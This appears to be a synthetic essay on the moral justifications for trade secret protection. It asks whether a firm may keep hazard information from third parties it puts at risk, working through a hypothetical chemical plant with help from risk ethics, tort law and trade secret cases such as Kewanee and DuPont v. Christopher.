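# Moral justifications for trade secret protection and their limits when outsiders bear the risk

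## What does trade secret law protect, and what about it needs a moral defence?

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a business keeps secret, such as a manufacturing process, a recipe, software code or a customer list. Trade secret law allows the business to sue people who steal the information or who reveal it in breach of a duty of confidence. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, dates the first English claim for damages to 1817 and the first American one to 1837. Statutes have since replaced much of the judge-made law. Every US state except New York has enacted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute of 1979, and Congress added a federal civil claim in 2016. Treaties require most other countries to offer some protection.

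Much of what firms keep secret matters only to their competitors, but some of it concerns dangers to other people, such as those who live beside a factory or drink from a well near a drilling site. Philosophers, judges and legal scholars have given several moral arguments for letting firms keep secrets, mostly with competitors in mind. Whether those arguments also justify withholding information about dangers to outsiders depends partly on how the law defines a trade secret.

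### The legal definition

The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), takes in all forms of "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information". A model instruction for juries, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, breaks the test into three parts:

- The information is actually secret: people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
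- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

None of these requirements is hard to meet. Passwords and confidentiality agreements usually count as reasonable measures, and the value need only be more than trivial. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, point out that all three measure what secrecy is worth to the firm. A firm that pays for locks and lawyers shows that it values secrecy more than the money it spends, but this doesn't tell a judge whether anyone else gains or loses.

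The definition of a trade secret used to be narrower. The version that American lawyers compiled in 1939, quoted by Risch (2007) in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, covered a process or device "for continuous use in the operation of the business" and excluded one-off facts such as the amount of a secret bid. Firms now claim far more. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, lists Google's claim over the water and energy needs of a data centre in North Carolina, and Uber's and Lyft's claims over their drivers' names. Part of the problem may be the value test. Dickinson, in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, argues that the statutory wording has encouraged courts to accept development costs or continued use as proof of value, without asking what a competitor would gain from the information.

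A firm whose information meets the definition has a right against misappropriation, which means getting, using or revealing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Congress named theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage among the improper means. The firm does not have a monopoly on the information. Congress expressly excluded independent derivation and reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how its maker produced it. In *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), the first full American account of the doctrine, the Massachusetts court had already said that the inventor of a secret process has no exclusive right against people who learn of it in good faith.

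Within that limit, the right binds even people who never signed an agreement, if they knew or had reason to know that the secret came to them through someone else's wrongdoing. *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018), a post on a law blog, gives the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, which sued Uber over files that an engineer had allegedly brought with him when he changed employers. Waymo had no contract with Uber, but it could still ask a court to stop Uber from using the information, which is a stronger remedy than money. The companies settled.

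Improper means of obtaining a trade secret are usually wrong on other grounds too, but not always. In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), the defendants photographed a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane. They had broken no other law by flying there or taking pictures, but a federal appeals court held that they had obtained DuPont's secrets improperly.

A patent works quite differently.

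| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| How a firm gets it | It applies, and an official examines the application | It keeps the information secret |
| What qualifies | A new, useful and non-obvious invention | Any information that is valuable because it is secret |
| What the public learns | How the invention works, from the published patent | Nothing |
| How long it lasts | A fixed term | As long as the secret does |
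| A rival who discovers the same thing independently | Infringes the patent | May use it freely |
| A rival who reverse-engineers the product | Still infringes by copying the invention | May use what it learns |

A patent holder publishes the invention and in return may exclude everyone else from it for some years. The holder of a trade secret publishes nothing and may be protected forever, so nobody can justify that protection by what the public learns from disclosure. No official examines a trade secret before protection begins, though a court may do so years later if somebody sues.

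### A plant, a town and three claims

Suppose a company makes an industrial solvent by a process no rival has worked out. From tests of the reactor, its engineers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a runaway reaction will send a toxic cloud over the nearby town, or about 3 per cent over thirty years of operation. The company is breaking no law. It keeps the test results in the same locked cabinet as the process manual, has its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and does not tell the town about the risk.

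The townspeople are third parties, meaning people whom a firm puts at risk although they are not its customers, workers, investors or contractors. A customer can ask what is in the solvent and buy elsewhere if the answer is unsatisfactory. A worker can ask about the reactor, hold out for better pay or equipment, or quit. These powers are often weak, and people cannot bargain over a danger they have never heard of, but customers and workers can at least refuse to give the company something it wants. A resident three streets away has no such leverage. The resident could move, at their own expense, but would have that reason to move only if they already knew about the reactor.

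The company might make any of three claims about the papers in the cabinet. The first, a claim to silence, is that it does no wrong by saying nothing about them. The second, a claim to enforcement, is that courts should punish or restrain anyone who takes or leaks them. The third, a claim to exemption, is that legislators should not make the company disclose them. People tend to group all three together as "trade secret rights", which can make a good argument for one seem to support the others.

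The company's freedom to keep quiet means only that it has no duty to speak. Enforcement imposes duties on other people, backed by a court, so it needs a separate reason that applies to them. Someone may refuse to tell the neighbours what the house cost, but a neighbour who works out the price has done nothing wrong. American law already follows this pattern, since a rival who works out the process from a bottle of solvent owes the company nothing.

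The step from enforcement to exemption fails for a different reason. A householder can have a burglar prosecuted for breaking in to photograph the wiring and must still let the fire inspector see it. Kapczynski makes the same point about trade secrets: the doctrine grew up to stop unfair dealing between rivals, and a legislature that requires disclosure is not dealing unfairly with anyone. The US Supreme Court took that view in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), when a syrup maker objected to a state law that made it reveal its ingredients. The judges held that a manufacturer's right to secrecy was subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product. Some later courts have been friendlier to firms and have treated certain forced disclosures as a taking of property. Even so, *Corn Products* shows that a legal system can protect secrets against thieves and still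 compel their owners to reveal them. (The Court spoke of what a seller owes the purchaser. Townspeople downwind of a reactor have purchased nothing.)

A legal exemption from disclosure also does not show that the company is morally justified in keeping quiet. Legislators might have good reasons not to require disclosure; perhaps any rule they could draft would be clumsy, or would send residents more paperwork than they could read. The company could still be wronging the town by its silence, as people wrong one another in many ways that no statute forbids.

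The difference between the claims matters in practice to an engineer at the plant who wants to warn somebody. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. As Buccafusco and colleagues note, the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or researchers. Because the plant is operating lawfully, there may be no violation to report, so the immunity might not cover even a confidential letter to the regulator. Enforcement can thus leave the town uninformed, even though nobody has argued that the company should be exempt from informing it.

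### Hazard information and production know-how

The cabinet holds two sorts of material. Hazard information consists of facts about whether an activity could hurt people, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how well the firm has guarded against it. Here it includes the one-in-a-thousand estimate, the path the cloud would take and the condition of the relief valves. Production know-how consists of facts about how to make the product, such as the catalyst, the temperatures and the order of the steps, which a competitor could use to copy it. The justifications for trade secrets apply most naturally to know-how, so it matters a good deal whether anyone can separate the two.

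It is sometimes easy to separate information about how a product performs from information about how to make it. Kapczynski cites a case in which airbag manufacturers wanted regulators to keep secret how their airbags performed, rather than how they built them. The argument failed. Knowing how an airbag behaves in a crash is far from enough to manufacture one.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a harder case because the names of the chemicals are both know-how and hazard information. Drillers force water, sand and these chemicals into rock to release oil and gas. A family could use the names to learn what may be in its well water, and the companies say a competitor could use them to reconstruct the mixture. Buccafusco and colleagues report that firms have withheld the names even from medical staff treating people hurt in fracking accidents. A pesticide toxicology study is hazard information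 on its face, but it also has commercial uses, because a competitor that can rely on it to register the same chemical need not pay for its own study.

The invented plant has some of both. A doctor treating the injured would need the name of the gas, and a rival chemist might infer part of the process from it. The chemist would learn very little from the likelihood of a release, the streets it would reach or the advice to stay indoors. The plant could therefore disclose much of what the town most needs without revealing the recipe.

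Buccafusco and colleagues are more pessimistic about sorting secrets in general. They argue that in many cases nobody can tell whether a secret is harmful until outsiders have examined it, and by then it is no longer secret. Charging firms a fee for secrecy would not discourage harmful secrets, they argue, because a firm values secrecy at least as much when the contents are damning. A judge or agency could examine secrets in private, but they doubt that either has the resources to do so at the necessary scale. Their argument is strongest where no one has yet done the analysis, as with an algorithm that may or may not be biased. At the solvent company, the analysis has been done and somebody already knows which papers describe a danger. A legislature could require the company to sort them, although it would then need some way to catch a company that sorted dishonestly.

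### Four justifications and a sceptic

Defenders of trade secrets commonly make four arguments. The first is that secrecy rewards innovation, because firms would spend less on developing new things if rivals could copy them at once. The second is that a firm owns the information because it produced it by its own work. The third is that copying the information is unjust enrichment, meaning a gain at the firm's expense that the copier has no right to keep. The fourth is that freedom of enterprise includes the freedom to decide what to tell others about one's business.

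Robert Bone, a law professor at the University of Texas, has long doubted that any argument of this kind supports a separate law of trade secrets. In a 1998 article he observed that most misappropriation is already wrong on some other ground, such as trespass or breach of contract. Where trade secret law goes further, he found a "normative vacuum" in which judges police commercial morality as they see fit. He recommended limiting protection mostly to contract. He renewed the challenge in Bone (2014), *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, accepting that broad protection would be desirable if its social benefits exceeded its costs, but arguing that nobody has evidence that they do.

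Bone's critics have mostly answered by pointing to the benefits of trade secret law. Risch argues that firms spend less on guarding secrets when they can rely on courts, and describes a client whose development centre in China had fingerprint scanners and almost no internet access, precautions the client did not take in the United States. Lemley argues that legal protection makes firms more willing to share what they know with employees and business partners. Bone replies that a partner who learns a secret in confidence cannot teach it to anyone else, and that lawsuits and detecting theft have their own costs. One client's precautions are weak evidence, and Bone has the stronger argument on the empirical point.

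The disagreement is sharpest over the aerial photographs of DuPont's plant. William Landes and Richard Posner, who share some of Bone's doubts, explain the ruling as a stretched version of trespass. Risch objects that the same photographs would have been lawful if the plant had held no secrets, which seems right. If so, the court was enforcing a duty that exists only because of the secret, between strangers who had promised each other nothing, and Bone can fairly ask where that duty comes from.

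His scepticism concerns enforcement. If he is right, the solvent company can still sue an engineer who signed a confidentiality agreement, but it has a much weaker complaint against a resident who photographs its corroded valves from the air. If Risch and Lemley are right, it has a remedy against competitors and departing staff. Neither view settles whether the company may stay silent or whether legislators may require it to disclose information, because both questions depend on what it owes the people living in the cloud's likely path.

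## What are people outside a firm owed when it puts them at risk?

The solvent company estimates that the plant has about a 97 per cent chance of running for thirty years without a release. If it does, nobody in the town will breathe the gas, and most residents will never learn that they might have. Philosophers disagree about whether the company will still have wronged them. The answer affects what the company should tell the town now, because it is easier to argue that people must be told about a risk if imposing it on them already needs a justification.

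### Can a risk wrong people it never harms?

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) holds that each of us has a claim against other people that they not cause us harm. By a claim she means a right against a particular person, who has a matching duty. She is much less sure that we have a claim against being put at risk. In one of her examples, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks that way to work sees it in time. If risk alone infringes a claim, the man has infringed the neighbour's, but he has also infringed the claims of everyone else he put at slight risk. That includes people who use the road occasionally, and even somebody in Hong Kong who might have changed plans, flown in and tripped. Thomson is reluctant to say that he infringed all their claims.

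Counting only high risks doesn't help much, because there was no single figure for how large the risk was. The log could have left the neighbour with a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, and each of these injuries had its own probability.

Thomson thinks it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, even if the chamber is empty, because it imposes a high risk of death on him and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible. She sees no reason to say that it harms him. On this view, an act can be wrong without infringing anybody's claim. The philosopher Smith replies that such an act has many of the signs of a rights infringement. No amount of pleasure could justify it, the victim or a bystander could use extreme force to prevent it, and the law could properly punish it. These features are hard to explain if the victim had no right at stake.

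On Thomson's account, the solvent company needs something to make the risk permissible, which might include a warning, but it does not follow that any resident has a right to that warning. If Smith is right, though, a resident could complain on her own behalf.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that putting others at risk calls for justification because it affects their autonomy, which depends on having a range of options. Someone who lays traps where a neighbour might walk closes off some of her routes, even if she never steps in a trap. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk affects autonomy. A trap in a remote forest makes no difference to the options of a person who spends her life in the city.

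A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, was not persuaded that risk reduces autonomy in this way. A resident who has never heard of the reactor can still walk down every street in town, and she will come to no harm on any of them if the reactor holds. This objection has some force against the idea that risk by itself takes options away, but less when the risk is concealed, because the company's silence takes away residents' option to consider the danger when deciding where to live or what precautions to take. A warning would restore that option but would not make the streets safer. Oberdiek's account therefore supports disclosure without implying that disclosure is enough.

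Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, has questioned whether risk is itself a harm. In a 1995 essay he discussed *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, an English case about a boy who injured his hip in a fall. The hospital failed to diagnose the injury for several days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding the disability, and awarded him a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords reversed the award in 1987. Perry argued that when the boy reached the hospital, his hip either could still be saved or could not. In his view, the 25 per cent figure described what doctors knew about patients like the boy, rather than something the boy had and the hospital took away.

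Much the same goes for the reactor. Somebody who knew the state of every bolt and valve might be able to say whether it would fail this year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure reflects that nobody knows this much. Oberdiek notes that fundamentally random processes would be an exception. Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, also denies that a risk of harm is itself a harm. He points out that this matters for compensation, because many people think a victim of wrongdoing is owed it only if the wrong also harmed them. On the other side, Handfield and Pisciotta argue in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that Perry's objections fail against David McCarthy's theory, on which people are liable for imposing risk on others.

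Perry's doubts matter much more to a resident's claim for money after thirty uneventful years than to a claim for a warning today, because the warning is meant to prevent burned lungs and deaths, which everyone agrees are harms. And if a probability reflects what somebody knows, the town's estimate of the risk is lower than the company's only because the company has withheld information.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson proposes that discussions of risk should start from everyone's prima facie right not to have others put their health or property at risk. This right holds unless something overrides it, so the task is to say what can. He rejects the answer common in professional risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total risks. Suppose gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The manager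 can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so the totals favour sending the repairman. Hansson says a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to such a high risk.

A rule that allowed a risk only when it benefited the person bearing it would be too strict, since it would stop nearly all traffic. But people can trade risks. Someone who lives beside a factory making goods she never buys may use goods from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Hansson's final rule allows people to endanger someone only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person. He added the word "equitable" because a system might put all the dangerous work on a lower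 class and leave its members only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it does not specify how to measure a fair share. Under the rule, the solvent company has to give reasons why this particular resident should live under the cloud's likely path, and it cannot rely on the value of solvents to the country as a whole. But the rule does not require that she hear those reasons, and an arrangement could be fair to her without her knowing anything about it. A right against unjustified risk therefore does not establish a right to information without a further argument.

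### Four arguments for telling the town

One such argument starts from consent:

- It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people for one's own gain unless they agree to it or something else justifies it.
- Nobody can agree to a risk they have never heard of.
- A firm that conceals a serious risk therefore cannot justify it by saying that people agreed to it.

In medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is normally impermissible without her sufficiently informed and voluntary consent. Hansson explains why a company can't be required to get the same kind of consent from every resident near its factory. If each of us could veto every risk that others impose, you could stop me driving through your town and I could stop you heating your house with coal. In a later article, *Informed Consent Out of Context*,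 Hansson (2006) argues that informed consent is poorly suited to decisions affecting whole groups. Consent still supports a more modest conclusion, that the company cannot say the residents chose to live near a chemical plant and took their chances, because they did not know what the chances were.

The argument from self-protection does not depend on agreement:

- People have a strong interest in protecting their own lives and health.
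- The firm has information that would help them do so, and they have no other practical way to get it.
- The firm could pass it on at little cost.
- It is wrong to withhold, when sharing would cost little, what other people need to protect themselves from serious harm.
- The firm should therefore tell them.

A firm might object that outsiders can learn of the danger in other ways, and sometimes they can. In the 1970s, workers making the pesticide DBCP compared notes and realised that many of them were unable to father children. *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, a law review article of 1984–85, recounts that researchers connected the chemical with sterility only after the workers had noticed this. But the workers shared a workplace and an unusual symptom. Hansson gives an example with neither, in which a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among a thousand people from 10.0 to 10.5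 per cent. Nobody could tell the five extra cancers from chance variation by counting the sick. As a rough rule, he says, epidemiologists can reliably detect an effect only if it raises the rate of a disease by at least a tenth. With the solvent plant, there are no injuries or illnesses to count until the release happens.

A firm may also challenge the premise about cost by saying that the information is valuable to its competitors. That objection is much stronger for the recipe than for the evacuation map.

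Self-protection has another limitation, which is that it applies to anyone who happens to know. A hiker who looked through the fence and saw a corroded valve would have the same information and much the same reason to speak. Most people would think that the company owes the town more than the hiker does. The third argument explains why:

- Whoever creates a danger to others for their own purposes must take reasonable care that it does not hurt them.
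- Where a serious danger remains after other precautions, reasonable care normally includes warning the people who face it.
- The company created the danger and knows that it remains.
- It should therefore warn the town, unless it has a stronger reason not to.

Thomson's treatment of harm supports the distinction between the company and the hiker. In her view, nobody has a claim to be saved. If someone leaves a baby on her doorstep on a freezing night and it dies while she sleeps, unaware that it is there, she has infringed no claim. But if the gas escapes, the company's own reactor will have killed the residents, and they did have a claim against being killed. American tort law draws a similar line. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, but it requires people who discover that their own earlier act has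 created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent that harm.

According to another Jotwell review, Oberdiek judges the imposition of a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, so he holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate the relevant facts before they act. On this view, a company can't escape the duty to warn by choosing not to test for dangers. Scientists rightly ask for strong evidence before they accept that a chemical causes a disease, but Hansson argues that it would be neither rational nor morally defensible to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of that standard. A company's duty to warn can therefore begin while its own experts are still unsure.

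The fourth argument concerns the town as a political community rather than as a set of individuals:

- People who share a serious risk are entitled to a say in whether it continues and on what terms.
- They cannot exercise that say if the firm hides the risk from them and from those who represent them.
- The firm should therefore not hide it.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts people into those who face a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it, and one person can have more than one role. The solvent company's directors decide and benefit, and if they live elsewhere, they face none of the danger, which falls entirely on the residents. The residents could vote for a council that wanted a second relief valve, or object when the company applied to expand, but only if they knew about the danger.

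Hansson rejects the idea that experts should settle such questions, partly because experts are sometimes wrong. He lists it among the myths of risk in lecture slides published by KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. In the 2004 article, he argues that for an outsider, the chance that the experts have made a mistake may be a large part of the danger. If so, people need to know not only the company's figure of one in a thousand but also how the engineers arrived at it, or at least that someone with no stake in the answer could check it. The argument from democratic control is weaker on who must receive the information, because an elected council or a regulator might be able to act on the town's behalf without every resident reading the file.

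### The right to know

Philosophical debate about the right to hazard information began with the workplace. In *The Right To Know In The Workplace*, Faden and Beauchamp (1982) described a growing consensus that workers have a right to know about health hazards and that somebody has a matching moral duty to tell them. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US federal research agency, had told the Senate in 1977 that workers had a right to know whether they were working with regulated hazards. In 1980, as Faden and Beauchamp note, federal rules guaranteed workers access to their medical and exposure records. Statutes later gave some similar rights to people living near industrial sites.

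Workers have an additional argument based on contract. They sell the company their labour and are entitled to know the terms, including the physical conditions, whereas residents have sold it nothing. But this is no reason to think that only workers have a claim, because people have an interest in not being poisoned whether or not the company employs them. If anything, the contract makes the workers' claim less urgent, because their wages may compensate them for some of the danger.

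Lani Watson's book *The Right to Know* (2021) gives a more general account, defending what she calls epistemic rights, or rights to goods such as information. 3:16 AM's *Lani Watson, The Right to Know* points out that philosophers who wrote about duties and knowledge had mostly asked what a person ought to believe and had paid less attention to what other people are obliged to reveal. According to Habgood-Coote's review of the book, Watson thinks such rights are necessary because we depend on others for information, even about our own bodies, and are therefore vulnerable to people who withhold or distort it.

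Cardiff University's *With the intent to defraud or mislead* applies the idea to Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue marketed the drug as lasting twelve hours while knowing that for some patients it did not. When it wore off early, patients could suffer withdrawal and an intense craving for more. The essay treats this as a violation of customers' epistemic rights, and says that false marketing often relies on withholding information. The solvent company has not lied to the town and has no customers there, so its silence is a less obvious violation. An epistemic right also needs some limit, or the residents would be entitled to the recipe as well as the risk estimate. The arguments from self-protection and the creation of danger limit the right to information that people need because of what the firm is doing to them.

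Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983) starts from the secret-keeper's side and argues that secrecy, unlike lying, is not presumptively wrong. People need some control over what others know about them to protect their plans, their property and their sense of who they are. Bok is warier of secrecy combined with power, because people who don't know the secret may then be unable to defend themselves. The case for letting someone keep a diary private therefore applies poorly to a company that withholds information about how its neighbours might die.

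In *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation* (1993), Lyndon, a law professor writing about chemical pollution, notes that Bok treats hiding as the defining feature of secrecy, so merely failing to mention something doesn't count. Lyndon observes that data which may be worth money to a firm when few people have it might help doctors identify a disease if many people had it. After reviewing the standard justifications for property and theories of privacy and liability, she goes further than Bok's general caution and concludes that the interest in health and environmental disclosure generally outweighs commercial secrecy.

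### Objections

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at slight risk. If the company must report a one-in-a-thousand danger, perhaps a driver must notify every household on the route. Rights theorists call a version of this the paralysis problem, because a right against all risk would forbid almost any action. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways out: counting only risks above some threshold, or allowing the risk and requiring compensation. It finds practical difficulties in both and regards the problem as apparently fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. That is hard because, as Robert Nozick had already seen, a tradition in which stealing a pin violates the owner's rights has no principled point at which to start ignoring small things.

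A right to information is easier to defend here than a right not to face the risk, because telling the town about the reactor does not shut it down. But notices have drawbacks, and people stop reading them, so notice should still be required only above some threshold of risk. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder suggests one way to think about that threshold. He separates risks that would unduly threaten people's well-being if everyone were free to impose them from risks whose general prohibition would unduly restrict people's freedom. Ordinary driving plausibly belongs in the second group. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that few are above one in 10,000. He notes that these are levels people do accept, which may differ from the levels they should accept.

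The solvent plant's risk is far above all of these thresholds. Suppose that a release would kill one in ten of the people in its path. Over thirty years, each of them would have about a 3 per cent chance of being there for a release, and so roughly a three in a thousand chance of dying in one. That is thirty times the highest threshold, so we can conclude that the company exceeds the acceptable risk without settling on an exact limit.

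The second objection is that a warning does nothing for people who cannot act on it. A family with no savings and a house that nobody will buy can't leave town, so after the warning it will face the same risk and worry more. Gibson (1984), in *The Case of the Burnside Foundry*, similarly argues that workers cannot give informed consent to a hazard unless they have an effective right to refuse the work. By the same reasoning, if the town's residents can't refuse the risk, their staying doesn't count as consent even after the company tells them about the reactor, and the company must still justify the risk in some other way.

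People who cannot leave can still protect themselves. They can learn to close the windows and stay inside when the siren sounds, and their doctors can learn what the gas does. They can also act together, which is how the DBCP case came to light. *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* explains that one site usually has too few workers for a study of health effects, so unions need the names of chemicals to combine evidence from several sites. In a campaign that began in 1977, 110 local branches of an American union requested such data, and more than half of the companies supplied at least some. Often, then, people are powerless only while they are separate and uninformed. There may be cases in which a danger is sudden, no precaution works and no authority can intervene. Self-protection then gives no reason for disclosure, and the remaining reason is that people are owed the truth about their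 own situation. That reason is much weaker, and other considerations could outweigh it.

Firms have also said that warnings cause alarm. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance*, a history of the right to know at work, has a chapter called "No Need to Alarm Employees". The worry is sometimes justified. If Thomson's victim learns the next morning that a stranger played Russian roulette on him in his sleep, he may be frightened for months, and the news comes too late for him to avoid the risk. A resident told about the reactor may also lie awake, and her house may lose value.

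The reactor is still running, so fear may lead people to do something about the danger, whereas fear of a danger that has passed achieves little. The house does lose value, but silence would mostly have passed that loss on to the next buyer, who would not have known about the risk. People might react badly to a vague announcement that the plant could be dangerous, which is a reason to tell them how likely a release is, what area it would affect and what they should do. A siren that nobody understands is more likely to cause chaos than a leaflet delivered a year earlier. Hansson adds that when the public and the experts disagree about a risk, something has gone wrong in how society divides up its intellectual work, but the public is not necessarily at fault. The company is poorly placed to judge how much truth the town can handle, since it benefits from telling the town nothing.

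The last and most serious objection is that the company's real duty is to make the reactor safe, and that a warning is a cheap substitute. Nineteenth-century American law gives this some support. An employer who warned workers of a danger could use the warning as a defence when one of them was hurt, because courts treated a worker who stayed on as having accepted the risk. A rule that required only warnings might let the solvent company post a notice at the gate and neglect the relief valves.

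A company owes the people it puts at risk both a reduction in the hazard and information about it. NIOSH's ethics guidance lists access to information about toxic exposures and the avoidance of dangerous working conditions under separate principles. Good engineering can reduce the chance of a release but seldom eliminate it, so residents need to know about the risk that remains. They also need some way to check whether the company has done the engineering. A firm that says its plant is safe but won't show anyone why it thinks so is asking residents to trust people who save money if repairs are put off. If a firm can remove a hazard at once, it should do that first, and it may then have little left to disclose.

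### When the claim is strongest

None of these arguments shows that a firm must reveal every hazard regardless of the consequences. How strong a reason against disclosure must be to justify secrecy depends on the danger.

The severity of the harm matters most obviously. Thomson distinguishes a one-in-ten chance of a bruise from a one-in-ten chance of death. Severity also affects whether people can take comfort in averages. Car safety rules cover so many accidents that choosing the rule with the lowest expected number of deaths will almost certainly lead to fewer deaths. Hansson points out that this reasoning fails for a rare event taken alone. A company with hundreds of plants might treat one disaster as part of its average, but a town with only one plant can't. Hansson argues that for the largest dangers, such as nuclear war, no number of other decisions could even out the loss.

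Irreversible harm strengthens the claim because it removes the chance to learn from the first mistake. If the factory's smoke only dirtied laundry, residents would soon notice and complain, and the company could change its filters. A gas that kills on first exposure doesn't allow for this, so whoever already has the information has to provide it beforehand.

The lack of consent matters because it leaves the firm without the most common excuse for endangering people. Hansson observes that it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to make their fortune. A racing driver who has studied the track has a weaker complaint about its dangers than a family whose garden a car lands in. Third parties who have never heard of the risk have the strongest complaint.

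A warning also has to contain information people can use. The residents could act on the cloud's likely path and the meaning of the siren, but they could do almost nothing with the temperature of the catalyst. People's claim to information is therefore strongest when it would change what they or their representatives do.

Finally, what people are owed depends on whether the firm could make up for the harm afterwards. If it could, there would be some case for letting it take the risk quietly and pay for any damage, as a builder pays for a cracked wall. But money cannot compensate the dead, and it may not reach the survivors. Suppose the solvent company is worth $50 million and a release would do $2 billion of damage. Most of the injured would get very little, and the company would have less reason to be careful because it could never lose more than it has. The gap would be wider still for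 the catastrophic risks that some AI developers attribute to their own technology. In such cases a promise to pay later gives people little protection, so they have more need of a warning while they can still use it.

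## Does the need to reward innovation justify keeping a hazard secret?

A strong claim to a warning can still be outweighed if meeting it would harm people enough in other ways. Economists argue that it might, because firms may invent less if legislators weaken trade secrets. Everyone would then lose something, including the people who live beside the factory, since they buy medicines too.

### From costly research to protected secrets

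The argument has six steps:

- Developing a new process is expensive, and much of the money goes on attempts that fail.
- Once one firm has made the process work, a rival can copy it for far less.
- The rival has no research bill to recover, so it can undercut the developer.
- A firm that expects this will spend less on research, and some useful processes will never exist.
- Secrecy delays copying and gives the firm a lead, during which it can charge enough to recover what it spent.
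- The law should therefore help firms keep secrets, at least where patents do not already reward them.

The facts of *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), a leading US Supreme Court decision on trade secrets, fit this argument closely. In 1949 Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began research on growing synthetic crystals for radiation detectors and produced one less than two inches across. By 1966 it had spent more than $1 million and could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Several employees then left to form or join a competitor, Bicron, which started up in August 1969 and grew its own 17-inch crystal in about eight months, compared with Harshaw's seventeen years.

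The Court held that federal patent law left room for Ohio to protect Harshaw's secrets. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that trade secret law encourages invention in areas that patents do not reach. Without that protection, he expected research to continue "although at a reduced level", with companies spending more on security and paying high salaries to the few employees who knew the whole secret. He thought small companies would suffer most.

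Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, likewise treated trade secrets as a supplement to patents. An inventor chooses secrecy when a patent would cost too much for what the invention is worth, or when the invention does not qualify for one. They also defended the rule permitting reverse engineering, because rivals who do it often learn enough to improve the product. Even the economic argument for trade secrets therefore does not support as much secrecy as possible.

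### Can legal protection reduce secrecy?

Lemley argues that trade secret law leads firms to hide less. When photographers flew over DuPont's unfinished chemical plant, the company could have blocked their view only by putting a temporary roof over the site, at what the court called "enormous expense". Legal protection made the roof unnecessary. A firm that relies on the law pays for a lawsuit only when somebody steals a secret, instead of paying for walls and guards to protect all of them.

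Lemley cites a 1990 study by Robert Sherwood of business in Mexico and Brazil, where companies could not count on the courts. Sherwood found that they limited what they told other people, even when sharing would have been more efficient. Such companies might hire armed guards, keep production in-house when an outside firm could do it better, or hire relatives because they trusted them more than better-qualified strangers.

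Legal protection also helps with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose someone offers to sell an idea for $1 million. The buyer cannot tell whether it is worth the price without hearing it, and after hearing it they no longer need to pay. If the law forbids the buyer to use what they learned in confidence, the seller can safely explain the idea first. A confidentiality agreement could provide the same protection, but Lemley notes that venture capitalists almost never sign one before reading a business plan.

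Only employees, licensees and investors learn more under these arrangements, and all of them must keep quiet. Lemley's argument gives the solvent company a reason to tell its own engineers about the reactor, but no reason to tell the town. Telling the engineers matters because an engineer who doesn't know that the mixture can react out of control is more likely to let that happen.

Legislators would make a mistake if they stopped enforcing secrecy over hazard information without requiring anyone to publish it. A company might react by showing its test results to fewer of its own staff. A duty to publish does not have this effect, because a company gains nothing by hiding published results from its staff.

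### Bone's and Hettinger's replies

Bone objects to the incentive argument. He says that nobody has shown a need for extra rewards in the areas patents leave out, and that these rewards do too much harm because others cannot build on inventions that are kept secret. Lemley agrees that excessive secrecy can reduce innovation overall, but he thinks this supports trade secret law, since firms would hide even more without it. They therefore disagree about how firms would behave if the law were weaker, which is hard to settle by argument.

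Burger's opinion in *Kewanee* unintentionally supports Bone's argument. Burger argued that trade secrets would not hold back science, citing historical research on discoveries that several people made independently. If one inventor hides a method, he reasoned, somebody else will probably find it soon. But then somebody else would probably have found it soon even if the first inventor had never tried. On that assumption, the reward for secrecy merely makes the discovery happen earlier, perhaps by only a year or two.

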